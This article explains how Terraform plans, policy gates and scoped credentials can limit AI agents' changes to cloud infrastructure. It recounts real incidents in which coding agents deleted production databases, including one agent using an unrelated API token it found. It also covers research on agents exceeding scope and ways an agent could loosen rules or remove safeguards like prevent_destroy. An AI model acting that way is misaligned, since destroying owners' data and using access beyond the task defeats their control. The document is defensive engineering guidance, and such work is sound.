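# Using policy checks and drift detection to limit what AI agents can change in cloud infrastructure

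## How Infrastructure as Code changes a cloud, and what a gate could guarantee

Infrastructure as Code (IaC) means describing cloud resources, such as servers, networks and databases, in text files that a tool uses to create, change or delete them. The most widely used tool is HashiCorp's Terraform. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) gives its market share as 62%. Before changing anything in the cloud, Terraform lists the changes it would make. A second program can check that list against written rules and block the changes if they break any. A later run can compare the cloud with the text files to find changes made outside Terraform.

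Teams adopted these checks to catch one another's mistakes. They now also use them to check changes that AI agents try to make to production systems. These agents are large language models (LLMs) that run in a loop and can edit files, run commands or call cloud interfaces. The checks themselves contain no learned model. How far they can limit an agent depends on a few conditions that the system's owner has to meet.

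### One small system in three versions

A shop might run its website on one network, one server and one database. An engineer describes each of the three in a block of the configuration, the text files that define what should exist. Terraform records the resources it manages and their last known settings in its state. The live infrastructure is what the cloud account actually contains.

| Resource | Configuration | State | Live infrastructure |
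|---|---|---|---|
| Network | private address range | network 01, same range | same |
| Server | small, inside the network | machine 41, small | machine 41, large |
| Database | private, backups for 7 days | database 07, private, 7 days | same |
| Test server | absent | absent | running |

During a busy weekend, somebody enlarged the server by hand, and somebody else started a test server from the cloud provider's web console. Neither used Terraform, so the live infrastructure now differs from its description. Engineers call this difference drift.

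Terraform needs a state because looking at the cloud does not reliably show which configuration block each object belongs to. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that early prototypes had no state and used tags on cloud objects to record this, but the approach failed because some resources, and some whole providers, do not support tags. Terraform also needs the state to delete things. If an engineer removes the server's block from the configuration, only the state still links that block to machine 41 and shows what else depends on it, which Terraform must know to delete things in the right order.

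The cloud has no central inventory. Yang and colleagues point out that a program can query the provider about a machine only if it already has a record of that machine. Terraform queries the machines in its state, so it will detect that the server has grown but will miss the test server.

### Plan, check, apply, compare

Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to keep database backups for 14 days instead of 7. The agent edits one line of the configuration and starts a run. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform first reads the current settings of the objects it already manages to update its record of them. It then compares the configuration with that record and proposes a list of actions, called the plan, that would make the cloud match the configuration.

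The shop's plan has two entries. One lengthens the backup period, and the other shrinks the server back to its old size because nobody wrote the weekend's fix into the configuration. Yang and colleagues describe this as the standard hazard of mixing Terraform with manual changes, because Terraform overwrites whatever differs from its configuration, sometimes causing downtime. Anyone who reviewed only the agent's edit would have seen one harmless line and missed the change to the server. A gate therefore needs to check the plan, not just the edited files.

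A plan lists each change as a creation, an update in place, a replacement or a deletion, and a small edit can cause a replacement. In the example in HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, changing one input makes Terraform delete a resource and create it again, because it cannot update that resource in place. That resource is only a randomly generated name, but AWS's *How CloudFormation works* describes a replacement that can lose data. In CloudFormation, Amazon's IaC service, renaming a database makes the service create a new database and delete the old one, and the data is lost unless somebody has backed it up.

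The admission check comes between the plan and the change. It evaluates the plan against policy-as-code, which means rules about permitted changes written in a language that a program can evaluate. The gate consists of this check and the machinery that stops a refused change. HashiCorp's *Run states and stages* describes the order of steps in HCP Terraform, the company's hosted service. After a successful plan, the service runs any rules for Open Policy Agent (OPA), which is an open-source rule evaluator and not an AI agent. It then estimates costs, and then runs any rules written in Sentinel, HashiCorp's own policy language.

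The effect of a failure depends on the kind of rule. A failed "hard-mandatory" Sentinel rule ends the run. A failed "soft-mandatory" Sentinel rule or a failed OPA rule that HashiCorp labels "mandatory" only pauses it. A person with permission to manage overrides can then let that one run continue. An owner who sees only the word "mandatory" on a settings page can't tell whether anyone can override the rule.

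If the run passes the gate, the apply step carries out the plan by calling the cloud provider's interfaces. The last step in the cycle is the drift check. Terraform has a refresh-only mode that looks for changes to managed objects and proposes to update only its own records. In the shop, it would report the enlarged server, and the owner could then reconcile the difference by restoring the old size or writing the new one into the configuration.

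Other tools vary the cycle. OpenTofu, an open-source fork of Terraform, keeps the same plan and apply commands. Version 1.7 added the ability to encrypt the state file, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenTofu Launches 1.7 Release Including Long-Requested State Encryption* (2024). Pulumi runs programs written in ordinary languages such as Python to compute the desired state, then compares the result with the state it last recorded. CloudFormation compares the new template with the original one to preview an update as a "change set". Kubernetes, which runs software in containers across a cluster of machines, has no single apply step. Kubernetes' *Controllers* describes loops that continually move the cluster towards the desired state. The check therefore happens earlier, when admission controllers intercept a request before the cluster stores it.

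### What an agent does in the cycle

AI agents already write a noticeable share of IaC. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) draws on 349,156 proposed changes to IaC files on GitHub from January 2025 to May 2026. Of the proposals that did not come from automation bots, such as those that update software versions, 12.3% carried traces of an AI agent, and this share grew over the period. The agents' proposals were about four times as large as those of humans. Of the proposals that openly came from an agent, 34.0% created new infrastructure, compared with 21.4% of those from humans.

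In many other cases, a developer had submitted the change under their own name, and only the commit records showed that an agent had worked on it. If stricter rules for agents are triggered by the name on a proposal, they will miss much of the agents' work, so it is safer to send everyone's changes through the same gate.

Within the cycle, an agent writes configuration, starts runs, reads the errors and tries again. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) measured how much the retries help. Its benchmark has 186 tasks, each with a request in plain English and a set of OPA rules that test whether the result does what the request asked. A configuration has to pass a check of its syntax and settings, then a Terraform plan, then the OPA rules. GPT-4o, now an old model, passed all three tests on 41.4% of tasks when it worked alone and had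 one attempt. It passed on 70.4% with access to documentation, and on 84.4% with up to three retries after reading the error messages. When Jouini put the text of the rules into the prompt as well, the figure rose to 93.0%.

Retries also changed the stage at which failures occurred. They cut GPT-4o's syntax failures from 27 to 8 and its planning failures from 19 to 7, while policy failures rose from 9 to 14. Jouini attributes the rise to configurations that had previously failed earlier tests but now reached the policy check. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, showed the same shift without any retries, with 28 failures at the policy stage against 18 for GPT-4o. As models improve, then, the early tests stop fewer configurations and leave more failures for the policy check to catch.

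In this benchmark the rules define the task, so an agent should keep trying until it passes. In a production gate the rules set limits, and each refusal also gives the agent information for its next attempt. Showing the agent the rules in the benchmark cut the remaining policy failures from 14 to 3, which is useful if the rules are good. If the rules have a gap, a persistent agent has more chances than a careless human colleague to unintentionally produce a change that gets through.

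HashiCorp's account of agent workflows argues that an agent's checks on its own work are not a control. It says that the loop of generating, planning, testing and retrying improves the work, but that an agent can still convince itself to make a wrong change that passes its own tests. In HashiCorp's words, "The agent can propose. It should not decide." HashiCorp sells the platform it recommends for making that decision, but the argument applies to any gate that runs outside the agent's reach, including one that a team assembles from free tools.

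### What a non-learned check gives an owner

A check is non-learned if it works by fixed rules, so the same input and policy always give the same verdict. LLMs do not offer this. Barrak and colleagues had two recent models from different vendors classify every proposed change under the same detailed instructions, and the two agreed on what the change did in 82% of cases. That is workable for a statistical study in which a human audit corrects the totals. But an owner deciding whether a particular change may delete a database would want to know which model was right if the two disagreed.

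Because the check is repeatable, the owner can save a plan that should fail and run the rules on it after every policy edit to see whether the edit lets it through. After an incident, an investigator can run the same plan against the same rules to see why it passed.

The second benefit is that an agent cannot change the result of a fixed rule by arguing for its change. The agent may write in a comment or commit message that the change is urgent or that the finance department approved it, but a rule that only compares a setting's planned value with a list of allowed values does not use that text. The protection covers only information the rule does not use. If the policy waives a limit for every resource tagged "approved", and the agent can write tags, the agent can grant itself the waiver.

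A fixed rule that reads a stale or incomplete plan will give the wrong answer, and will give it again on every rerun. Bad input affects LLM agents too. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) tested them at diagnosing faults in running cloud services. When one tool silently returned nothing in place of real data, a standard agent's success at detecting faults fell from 50% to 40%, and at locating them from 22.2% to 11.1%. The test used a mid-sized open model, and diagnosis is harder than reading a plan, so these figures are a poor guide to how well a leading model would check policies.

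A fixed rule can also be wrong. Jouini's benchmark revises an older one, partly by repairing its policy rules. Some rules contained malformed expressions, and others rejected valid configurations because a value was unknown until the apply step. The rules had these errors even though specialists had written them for publication and had a reference solution to test each one on. A rule that wrongly accepts changes can stay in a policy for years, because nobody complains as they would if their change were wrongly refused.

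### The claim and its five conditions

At most, a gate of this kind can support the claim that every production change satisfies the policy and that the policy expresses what the owner wants. The gate limits what an agent can change, but it does not show that the agent does anything useful within that limit. It also covers only changes, and an agent can read a password from a file without changing anything in the cloud. HashiCorp's documentation warns that state files can contain secrets and that saved plans store sensitive values in readable form.

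The claim rests on five conditions:

1. Every change passes through the gate.
2. The plan that the tool applies is the plan that the gate checked.
3. The plan shows every effect that matters.
4. The rules express the owner's intent.
5. The agent cannot alter the rules or their exceptions, an exception being a recorded permission for a named change or resource to break a rule.

If conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5 hold, every production change satisfies the owner's policy. Each change has a plan that the gate accepted (condition 1), the cloud received that plan and no other (condition 2), accepting the plan means accepting its effects (condition 3), and the gate applied the owner's rules (condition 5). These four conditions don't establish that the policy itself is good, which is the subject of condition 4.

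Without condition 1, the gate may have no plan to check. If the shop's agent also holds credentials for the cloud account, it can open the database to the internet with one command, without producing a plan. Yang and colleagues report from interviews at a major cloud provider that engineers bypass IaC to respond to incidents, tune performance and debug live systems, because a direct command is quicker. An agent with the same access and the same urgent task can take the same shortcut, even without bad intent. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* warns that anyone using the option to skip human approval should make sure that no one can change the infrastructure outside the Terraform workflow.

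Condition 2 can fail simply because time passes between the check and the apply. If a pipeline runs the apply command without a saved plan file, Terraform makes a new plan and carries that out. Suppose the gate checked the shop's backup change on Friday, when the plan had one entry. If somebody enlarges the server by hand before the pipeline applies the change on Monday, the new plan has two entries, and the gate has not checked the second. With a saved plan file, Terraform performs only the operations in the file, which is why HashiCorp suggests saved plans for automated pipelines.

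A gate may also check the right plan and still miss an effect, which is how condition 3 fails. For example, no plan for the shop will ever mention the test server. In large organisations, reading every resource takes too long, so teams tell Terraform to skip the refresh and rely on its cached record. HashiCorp acknowledges that the plan may then be incomplete or incorrect. Some values are also unknown until the plan is applied. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the plan for a new server does not show whether it will get a public internet address, so a rule against public servers would have no value to test. Even a complete plan may not match the result. Abuzakuk and colleagues note that bugs in modules, provider plugins or cloud interfaces can leave a new machine without the security groups, or firewall rules, that the configuration specified.

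A failure of condition 4 is harder to notice because every part of the system still works. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) uses the category "intent errors" for infrastructure that is technically valid but doesn't serve its purpose. A change can also comply with a policy and still defeat the policy's purpose. Suppose the shop's rules forbid deleting the database or making it public. An agent told to cut the monthly bill could reduce the backup period to zero days. The change would pass both rules, and the owner would discover the missing backups only when the database failed.

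Without condition 5, the verdicts stay repeatable, but the owner no longer controls the rules behind them. If the agent can edit and merge changes in the repository that holds the policy files, it can loosen a rule in one change and then make another that the original rule would have blocked. Overrides raise the same problem. HashiCorp states that an agent "without policy-admin or override permissions" cannot bypass mandatory policies. An agent that works under an administrator's account may well have both, so the owner has to check that account's permissions.

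## Making the checked pipeline the agent's only route to production

The first condition, that every change passes through the gate, depends mainly on who holds cloud credentials. Agents have deleted production systems without passing through any gate, using access they got from ordinary places such as a developer's laptop or a forgotten file.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Late on 26 February 2026, an AI agent deleted the infrastructure behind the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering. The platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Alexey Grigorev, who ran the platform, describes the evening step by step in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which could use his access to Amazon Web Services (AWS).

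A server-side gate runs on a separate service, makes its own plan from the configuration an agent submits, and applies that plan only if it passes the rules. Grigorev had no gate. If he had used a server-side one, only some of the evening's actions would have gone through it.

The trouble began when Grigorev moved a second website to AWS and added it to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform. Claude advised him to keep the two apart, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. A gate would have checked this change and probably accepted it, since adding a website to an existing configuration is routine.

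At about 10 p.m. the agent ran a plan and then an apply. Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform treated the account as empty and planned to create everything again. He noticed the long list of creations and stopped the apply, but it had already created some duplicates. A server-side gate would have received this plan too, but a rule that only forbids deletions would have allowed it, because the plan contained none. The problem probably would never have come up, though, because a service that stores the state doesn't lose it when a user changes computers.

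Grigorev then asked the agent to work out which resources were duplicates and delete only those. The agent used AWS's command-line tool, which calls the provider directly. These deletions produced no plan for the gate to check, so even strict rules would not have stopped them.

Meanwhile, Grigorev copied his Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the two sets of resources. When the agent unpacked the archive, the old state file, which described the real course platform, replaced the new one, which described the duplicates. Grigorev did not notice. The gate would have missed this replacement too, because on a laptop it is only one file overwriting another. If a service holds the state, replacing it takes a separate permission that an agent doesn't need if it only writes configuration.

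The agent then reported that it could not finish the cleanup from the command line and would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything recorded in the state. It explained that Terraform should remove what Terraform had created. That would have been correct with the new state file, but the old one was in place, so the command deleted the database, the private network, the container cluster, the load balancers and the machine administrators connect through.

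A gate could easily have stopped this last step, because a destroy run also produces a plan, and this one would have listed the production database as a deletion. But the plan would have reached the gate only if the agent couldn't run the same command on the laptop with Grigorev's credentials.

Grigorev was present the whole time and had already stopped one bad apply. At the decisive step, he judged the change by the agent's description, which sounded sensible. The list of resources would have shown the mistake, but the command ran with the option that skips Terraform's confirmation prompt, so he didn't have to read it.

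The automated snapshots disappeared along with the database. Grigorev paid for a higher tier of AWS support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill, and the support staff found a snapshot he could not see in his console. AWS restored the database 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

### Permissions wider than the task

Unlike Grigorev, who knew that his agent was working on production, Jer Crane thought that his was working on a test system. Crane founded PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers try out changes. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider,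 using an API token (a digital key) that it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. In a statement quoted in heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, Crane says he had no idea the token also allowed every other operation in Railway's interface, including deleting volumes.

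Railway's account agrees on the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that this token covered the whole account. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a safer token. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane writes that nobody can limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower tokens for a single workspace or project, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

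Each is partly right. As Abdelwahab describes them, the tokens differ in how much of the account they cover, not in which operations they allow. A project token would have kept the agent out of other projects, but it would still have let the agent do more than manage domains.

Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped. Deletions made in its web dashboard took effect only after 48 hours, and customers could undo them until then. But the agent used the API, where deletions took effect immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API too.

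Several articles repeat Crane's first statement that his newest usable backup was three months old, but this is out of date. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports his message of 27 April saying that Railway had recovered the data. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both got their data back from copies that they could not see and had not arranged, so owners can't plan on this kind of recovery.

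Accounts conflict about a third incident, at Amazon. The *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change an AWS system in mid-December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of that report, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed.

In its reply, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the disruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon did not say how long the disruption lasted or what Kiro had done. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using "a role with broader permissions than expected" and that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. The newspaper also reported a second outage, which Amazon denied. A spokesperson told GeekWire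 that this event happened elsewhere in Amazon, not in AWS.

An owner does not need to settle who was to blame, because the same precaution applies whether Amazon's account or the newspaper's is right. If an engineer's role is too broad, any agent working under it also has too much access. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack points out that the company did not explain who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

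Some press reports confused this outage with separate failures of Amazon's retail website, which the company addressed in a second public correction in March 2026. Amazon said that only one of those failures involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer had followed wrong advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before staff met to discuss it. Limiting the agent's credentials would not have prevented the wiki failure, because a person made the change, which is another reason to send everyone's changes through the same gate.

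### Instructions are not a boundary

Crane writes that PocketOS's project configuration contained explicit safety rules for the agent. When he asked the agent afterwards to explain what it had done, it listed rules it had broken, including one against destructive Git commands, such as those that overwrite a project's code history, unless the user asks for them. Read literally, that rule does not cover storage volumes.

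The agent's apparent confession is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. Live Science notes that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation. Crane concludes that system prompts, the standing instructions an agent receives, are "advisory, not enforcing".

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured how often agents overstep when their instructions are harmless but vague. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of operations tasks, such as deleting a stale branch of code or rolling back a release. They modelled each one on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour, and wrote it in 32 versions, which makes 2,208 prompts. The versions vary in three ways:

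- how clearly the prompt states the intended action (four levels)
- how exactly it identifies the target, from a full name to a phrase like "the old one" (four levels)
- whether it places the operation on a contained system or on a shared production system, which the paper calls the blast radius (two levels)

Only the wording changes. The environment, the tools and the correct action stay the same, so any difference in behaviour comes from the instruction.

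After each run, a program compared the system with its earlier state and recorded a violation if the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task required. Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of agent software and model. Depending on the combination, the agent crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. The range is 27.0% to 46.3% if the total also includes runs in which the agent asked a question or stopped. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the higher range as a share of all runs, and other sources may repeat the error.

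Vague descriptions of the target did the most damage. When the prompt named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were fully correct. With the vaguest description, that figure fell to 8.6%, and the agent changed a wrong object in 75.1% of those runs. Agents often guessed when they could have asked. Even with an exact target, the agent did more than the task needed in 31.4% of the runs in which it acted.

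Agents acted almost as often when the prompt described a shared production system (64.0% of runs) as when it described a contained system (65.5%). The test compared only two wordings, but the difference was small in all five combinations. Telling an agent "this is production" therefore seems to be a poor safeguard.

Agents did worst on the kind of work that a cloud gate has to control. They exceeded the scope in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic tasks, and in 77.2% on tasks involving infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. No other category went above 37.6%. Ji and colleagues explain that these tasks go through shared mechanisms, such as routing rules and quotas, so an edit can affect much more than the object in the request. They treat the 77.2% as a trend, not a precise estimate, because that category has few tasks.

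The agents ran with confirmation prompts switched off, in containers that imitated real systems. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. None is among the strongest of late 2026, so the exact rates probably won't hold for a current leading model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions, all of which had minimal real-world impact.

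Confirmation prompts would help somewhat, but Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users of Claude Code approve 93% of permission requests. Although most of those requests may well be harmless, somebody who approves nearly everything can easily approve a harmful one out of habit. Grigorev let the destroy command run because the reason for it sounded right.

Removing an agent's permission to take a harmful action makes that action impossible, while instructions and prompts only make it less likely. The owner can also verify in advance that the permission is gone. Sending changes through a pipeline helps when a user describes a target vaguely, because the plan lists the exact address of each resource. A rule can then protect the production database however the user referred to it. However, if the user could have meant either of two unprotected test servers, a rule can't resolve the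 ambiguity.

### Closing the other routes

The procedure below extends HashiCorp's design for agents that use HCP Terraform by adding separate read and write roles and a route for emergencies. Most of it also applies to a pipeline built from free tools.

1. Give the agent its own identity.
2. Keep cloud credentials out of the environment in which it works.
3. Have the pipeline obtain a short-lived credential for each run.
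4. Use one role for planning and another for applying.
5. Put systems that must not affect each other in separate cloud accounts or projects.
6. Provide an emergency route for people, and record every use.

HashiCorp recommends that the agent never use a person's standing access. It should have its own identity, limited to a single project, with a token for the Terraform service rather than for the cloud. The agent can commit only to feature branches, which are working copies of the code. A person approves the merge into the protected branch, and the merge starts the run that may change production. A separate identity lets the owner revoke the agent's access without revoking an engineer's, and see in the logs which runs the agent started. Someone also has to choose the agent's permissions, which should not include overriding a failed rule. In the Kiro case, by Amazon's account, the engineer's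 role was broader than anyone expected.

The agent's environment includes everything its process can read. On a laptop, that means environment variables, saved login sessions, configuration files in the home directory and every other project on the disk. On a cloud machine, it also includes any role attached to the machine. Searching all these places for keys is unreliable, as PocketOS found. It is safer to start the agent in an empty container or virtual machine and copy in only the files it needs, so that the owner does not have to find and remove every key. HashiCorp also keeps this sandbox separate from the machine that runs Terraform, so that the agent cannot extract the credentials used in a run.

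Other secrets need the same care. An agent with the password to a production database can empty the tables while every cloud resource still matches its configuration, so no Terraform plan would list the change.

The pipeline needs to log in to the cloud, and a permanent key stored there could be stolen. HashiCorp's design instead uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service prove an identity to another. At the start of a run, HCP Terraform issues a signed token that identifies the run and its project. The cloud provider verifies the signature, checks the token's details against a trust rule the owner wrote, and returns a temporary credential for one role. HCP Terraform revokes that credential when the run ends. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud support this exchange.

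The owner has to check how narrow the trust rule is. If it accepts any run from the organisation, a run in the agent's sandbox project could obtain the production role. A short-lived credential can also still do damage before it expires, since the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

The pipeline can partly address that problem by planning under a read-only role and switching to one with write access once the plan has passed. The read-only role matters because planning runs the provider plugins that the agent's configuration calls for before any rule has evaluated the plan. HashiCorp's design further limits the agents' choices by having them build from approved modules, which are reusable blocks of configuration.

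A read-only role is also useful for investigations. The agent's own environment needs no credentials if a separate tool holds the role and answers the agent's queries. Grigorev's agent could have identified the duplicates this way. He could then have removed them with a destroy run on the new state file, whose plan would have listed only the duplicates. Reading also carries risks, so the role should give access to a database's settings but not its customer records.

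Separate accounts limit the damage when other controls fail. HashiCorp matches each Terraform project to its own cloud sub-account, and each agent to one workspace with its own state, so a credential for one account doesn't work in another. Grigorev saved a few dollars a month by running his course platform and another website in a shared setup, but this let a command meant for the other website reach the course platform. He is now considering separate AWS accounts for development and production. PocketOS had a staging environment, but its token worked across the whole Railway account, so anyone with the token could act outside staging.

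Access to backups should be limited as well. Grigorev now keeps some backups outside Terraform's control and has turned on deletion protection. Every night, an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query to confirm that the backup works. An owner could also store a copy in an account where neither the agent nor the pipeline can delete anything. That copy would survive even if the gate wrongly allowed a destroy run.

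Some repairs cannot wait for the pipeline, and sometimes the pipeline itself is broken. If the owner offers no official way to bypass IaC during an incident, engineers are likely to keep private credentials, and an agent on the same machine may find them. A better arrangement is an emergency role that only named people can use. Using it requires a reason and a second person's agreement, and access expires after about an hour. Each use should alert the rest of the team. Afterwards, somebody has to write the repair into the configuration, as with the shop's enlarged server.

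To check the arrangement, the owner can list every identity in the production account that can change anything. Only the pipeline's writing role, the emergency role and the provider's own services should remain on the list. At first, it will probably also include old deployment scripts and engineers' everyday accounts. The engineers' accounts matter even if no agent has its own login, because an agent running in an engineer's terminal can do whatever the engineer can.

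### Who should run Terraform

HashiCorp and Grigorev give agents different roles. In HashiCorp's operating model, agents propose changes and start runs, and the platform that already governs human engineers controls which changes go through. Grigorev no longer lets agents execute Terraform commands. He has disabled Claude Code's permissions to run commands and write files, and he reviews each plan and runs the commands himself.

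Grigorev's rule costs no money, and he could adopt it the day after the deletion. But every change has to wait for him, and a tired reviewer can miss a line in a long plan. The agent no longer sees the error messages that made retries so useful in Jouini's benchmark, so somebody has to pass them on or accept worse configurations. The rule also depends on a setting in the agent's software. If the same computer still holds cloud credentials, changing that setting lets the agent change production directly again.

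HashiCorp's model takes more work to set up, because a team has to buy or build the platform, move its state there, create the identities and write the policies. The platform also becomes a serious risk, because it can change every account it serves, and all routine changes stop when it is down. People still have to review changes, since HashiCorp's design includes explicit approval before an apply as well as the policy checks. A team whose agents produce many more changes will therefore have many more to approve. If it drops the approval step to save time, it relies on the written rules alone, and HashiCorp itself says that the platform is "only as strong as the boundaries teams configure".

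The full platform is probably not worth the effort for one person who changes a single production system a few times a month. Grigorev's rule is enough if the state is stored remotely and the agent cannot access credentials. A team with several agents will find it hard to run every command by hand.

A team can also take a middle course, letting the agent submit configuration to the pipeline and start plan-only runs under the reading role, so it still gets its error messages. A person then reads the plan and starts the apply. This keeps Grigorev's requirement that a human carry out each change, but enforces it through the cloud's own permissions, so nobody can undo it by changing a setting on a laptop. The team can later allow routine changes to go through automatically, one project at a time.

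## What a plan shows a reviewer, and what it leaves out

Once the pipeline is the agent's only route to production, the owner relies on the plan. Condition 2 requires that the plan applied to the cloud be the one the gate checked, and saved plan files mostly ensure this. Condition 3, that the plan shows every effect that matters, is harder to meet. Terraform can't predict some values, doesn't inspect the contents of scripts or databases, and may run an agent's code before the plan is checked against any rule.

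### Three changes in one plan

Suppose the shop's owner has returned the server to its old size and now asks the agent to add a cost-centre tag to the network, enlarge the server and encrypt the database's storage. The agent edits one line for each request. Terraform's plan ends with the summary "1 to add, 2 to change, 1 to destroy".

| Resource | Edit | Planned action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
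| Network | new tag | update | none that customers notice |
| Server | small to large | update | a restart |
| Database | encryption off to on | replace | Terraform deletes the database and creates an empty one |

The two changes are the tag and the server size. The addition and the deletion are both the database, because Terraform counts a replacement as one of each. According to AWS's *Encrypting Amazon RDS resources*, Amazon's managed database service can encrypt a database only when it is created, so encryption can't be turned on for an existing one.

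The database line matters most because the owner can't undo it by reverting the edit. Removing the tag or shrinking the server takes a minute, but turning encryption off again would only create another empty database. The automatic backups may not help either. AWS warns that CloudFormation deletes all automated snapshots when it replaces a database and keeps only manual ones.

A reviewer can easily miss this. In the edited files, one word changes from "false" to "true", on a setting that any security team would want on. The summary's "1 to add" suggests that the shop is gaining something. The summary doesn't name the database, and it would read the same if the agent were replacing a disposable test machine.

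In the HashiCorp forum thread *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*, a user ran into the same replacement when adding the encryption line made Terraform plan to destroy the database. The `prevent_destroy` setting in the user's configuration prevented this by making the plan fail with an error. But the error message lists disabling that setting as one way to continue. An agent that reads errors and tries again might well do that, since the setting is in the file it is already editing.

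A reply to ooh in *Upgrading AWS RDS instance size, should I be using Terraform?* ranks three protections against deleting a database. It puts credentials that lack permission to delete databases first, a rule that reads the saved plan and rejects any database deletion second, and `prevent_destroy` last, because people can remove it by accident.

The shop can still encrypt its database. AWS describes a method that involves taking a snapshot, making an encrypted copy of it and restoring a new database from the copy. The shop would have to stop taking orders first, because the copy lacks anything written after the snapshot. A gate should therefore block the agent's one-line change and send the request to a person who can schedule the migration.

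### The fields a rule can read

A saved plan is a binary file, which the command `terraform show -json` converts into structured text for other programs. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* documents each field. The planned actions are in a list called `resource_changes`, where a shortened entry for the shop's database would look like this:

```json
{
  "address": "aws_db_instance.shop",
  "change": {
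    "actions": ["delete", "create"],
    "before": {"id": "database-07", "storage_encrypted": false},
    "after": {"storage_encrypted": true},
    "after_unknown": {"id": true},
    "replace_paths": [["storage_encrypted"]]
  },
  "action_reason": "replace_because_cannot_update"
}
```

Terraform lists a replacement in the `actions` field as "delete" and "create", in the order it will carry them out, rather than as a single "replace" value. HashiCorp chose this form so that a program can find every deletion by looking for "delete" anywhere in the list. A rule that looks only for entries whose sole action is "delete" would block outright deletion of the database but allow this replacement.

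The `before` and `after` fields hold the resource's settings before and after the change. Two other fields mark which of those values are sensitive. Any tool that shows the plan to a reviewer, or returns it to the agent as feedback, has to use those marks to hide passwords and other secrets.

For a replacement, `replace_paths` shows which setting forced it, and `action_reason` gives a short code for the cause. For a deletion, the code can show that someone removed the resource's block from the configuration, or lowered the number of copies, leaving this one surplus. These codes help a reviewer tell a deliberate deletion from a side effect. HashiCorp treats them as display hints that may change between versions, so a rule should depend on `actions` and use the code only to explain the result.

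If an engineer or agent renames a resource, `address` holds the new name and `previous_address` the old one. A rule that protects the production database by name needs to check both.

The plan's `resource_drift` list records drift, meaning changes made outside Terraform. For the server that somebody enlarged by hand, `resource_drift` would have shown the manual change and `resource_changes` would have shown the planned return to the old size, so a reviewer could tell that the plan would reverse a colleague's repair. A long-running system may have a lot of drift unrelated to the proposed change, so the plan also lists the attributes that influenced it, and a program can use that list to filter out the unrelated drift.

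A gate should check the plan's overall status before checking individual resources. If `errored` is true, planning failed partway, so the plan may omit deletions that Terraform didn't reach. If `complete` is false, at least one more round of planning and applying is expected, and the gate has to check that round too. The gate should also reject a plan whose major format version it doesn't support.

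Some command options leave resources out of the plan. The `-target` option limits planning to chosen resources and whatever they depend on. According to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*, Sentinel rules check only that subset of planned changes. A newer option, `-invoke`, limits the plan to one action, such as running a function in the cloud. The pipeline should set these options and reject runs where the agent has chosen them.

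### Tying the approval to the apply

When an agent or engineer proposes a change in a connected repository, HCP Terraform automatically makes a speculative plan, which reviewers can read but nobody can apply. After the merge, it makes a new plan and, if the owner has turned on automatic applies, applies it once planning succeeds. HCP Terraform checks both plans against the rules, but the person who approved the proposal saw only the speculative one. HashiCorp advises checking the final plan before applying it, because other changes to the system may have altered the proposal's effect.

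A saved plan closes most of this gap. The pipeline writes the plan to a file, converts that file to JSON for the rules, shows a person a summary generated from the same file, and then passes the file to the apply command. It must never accept JSON that the agent produced, because nothing would guarantee that it matches the file Terraform applies. The pipeline should also keep the file where the agent cannot write, and compare a checksum before the apply to confirm that the file has not changed since it passed.

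Terraform runs its own check at this point, as a reply to kansberry explains in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. Each version of the state has a lineage, which stays the same for the life of that state, and a serial number, which rises each time Terraform stores a new version. Terraform records both in a saved plan when it creates the plan. When asked to apply the plan, Terraform fetches the latest state and rejects the plan unless both identifiers match.

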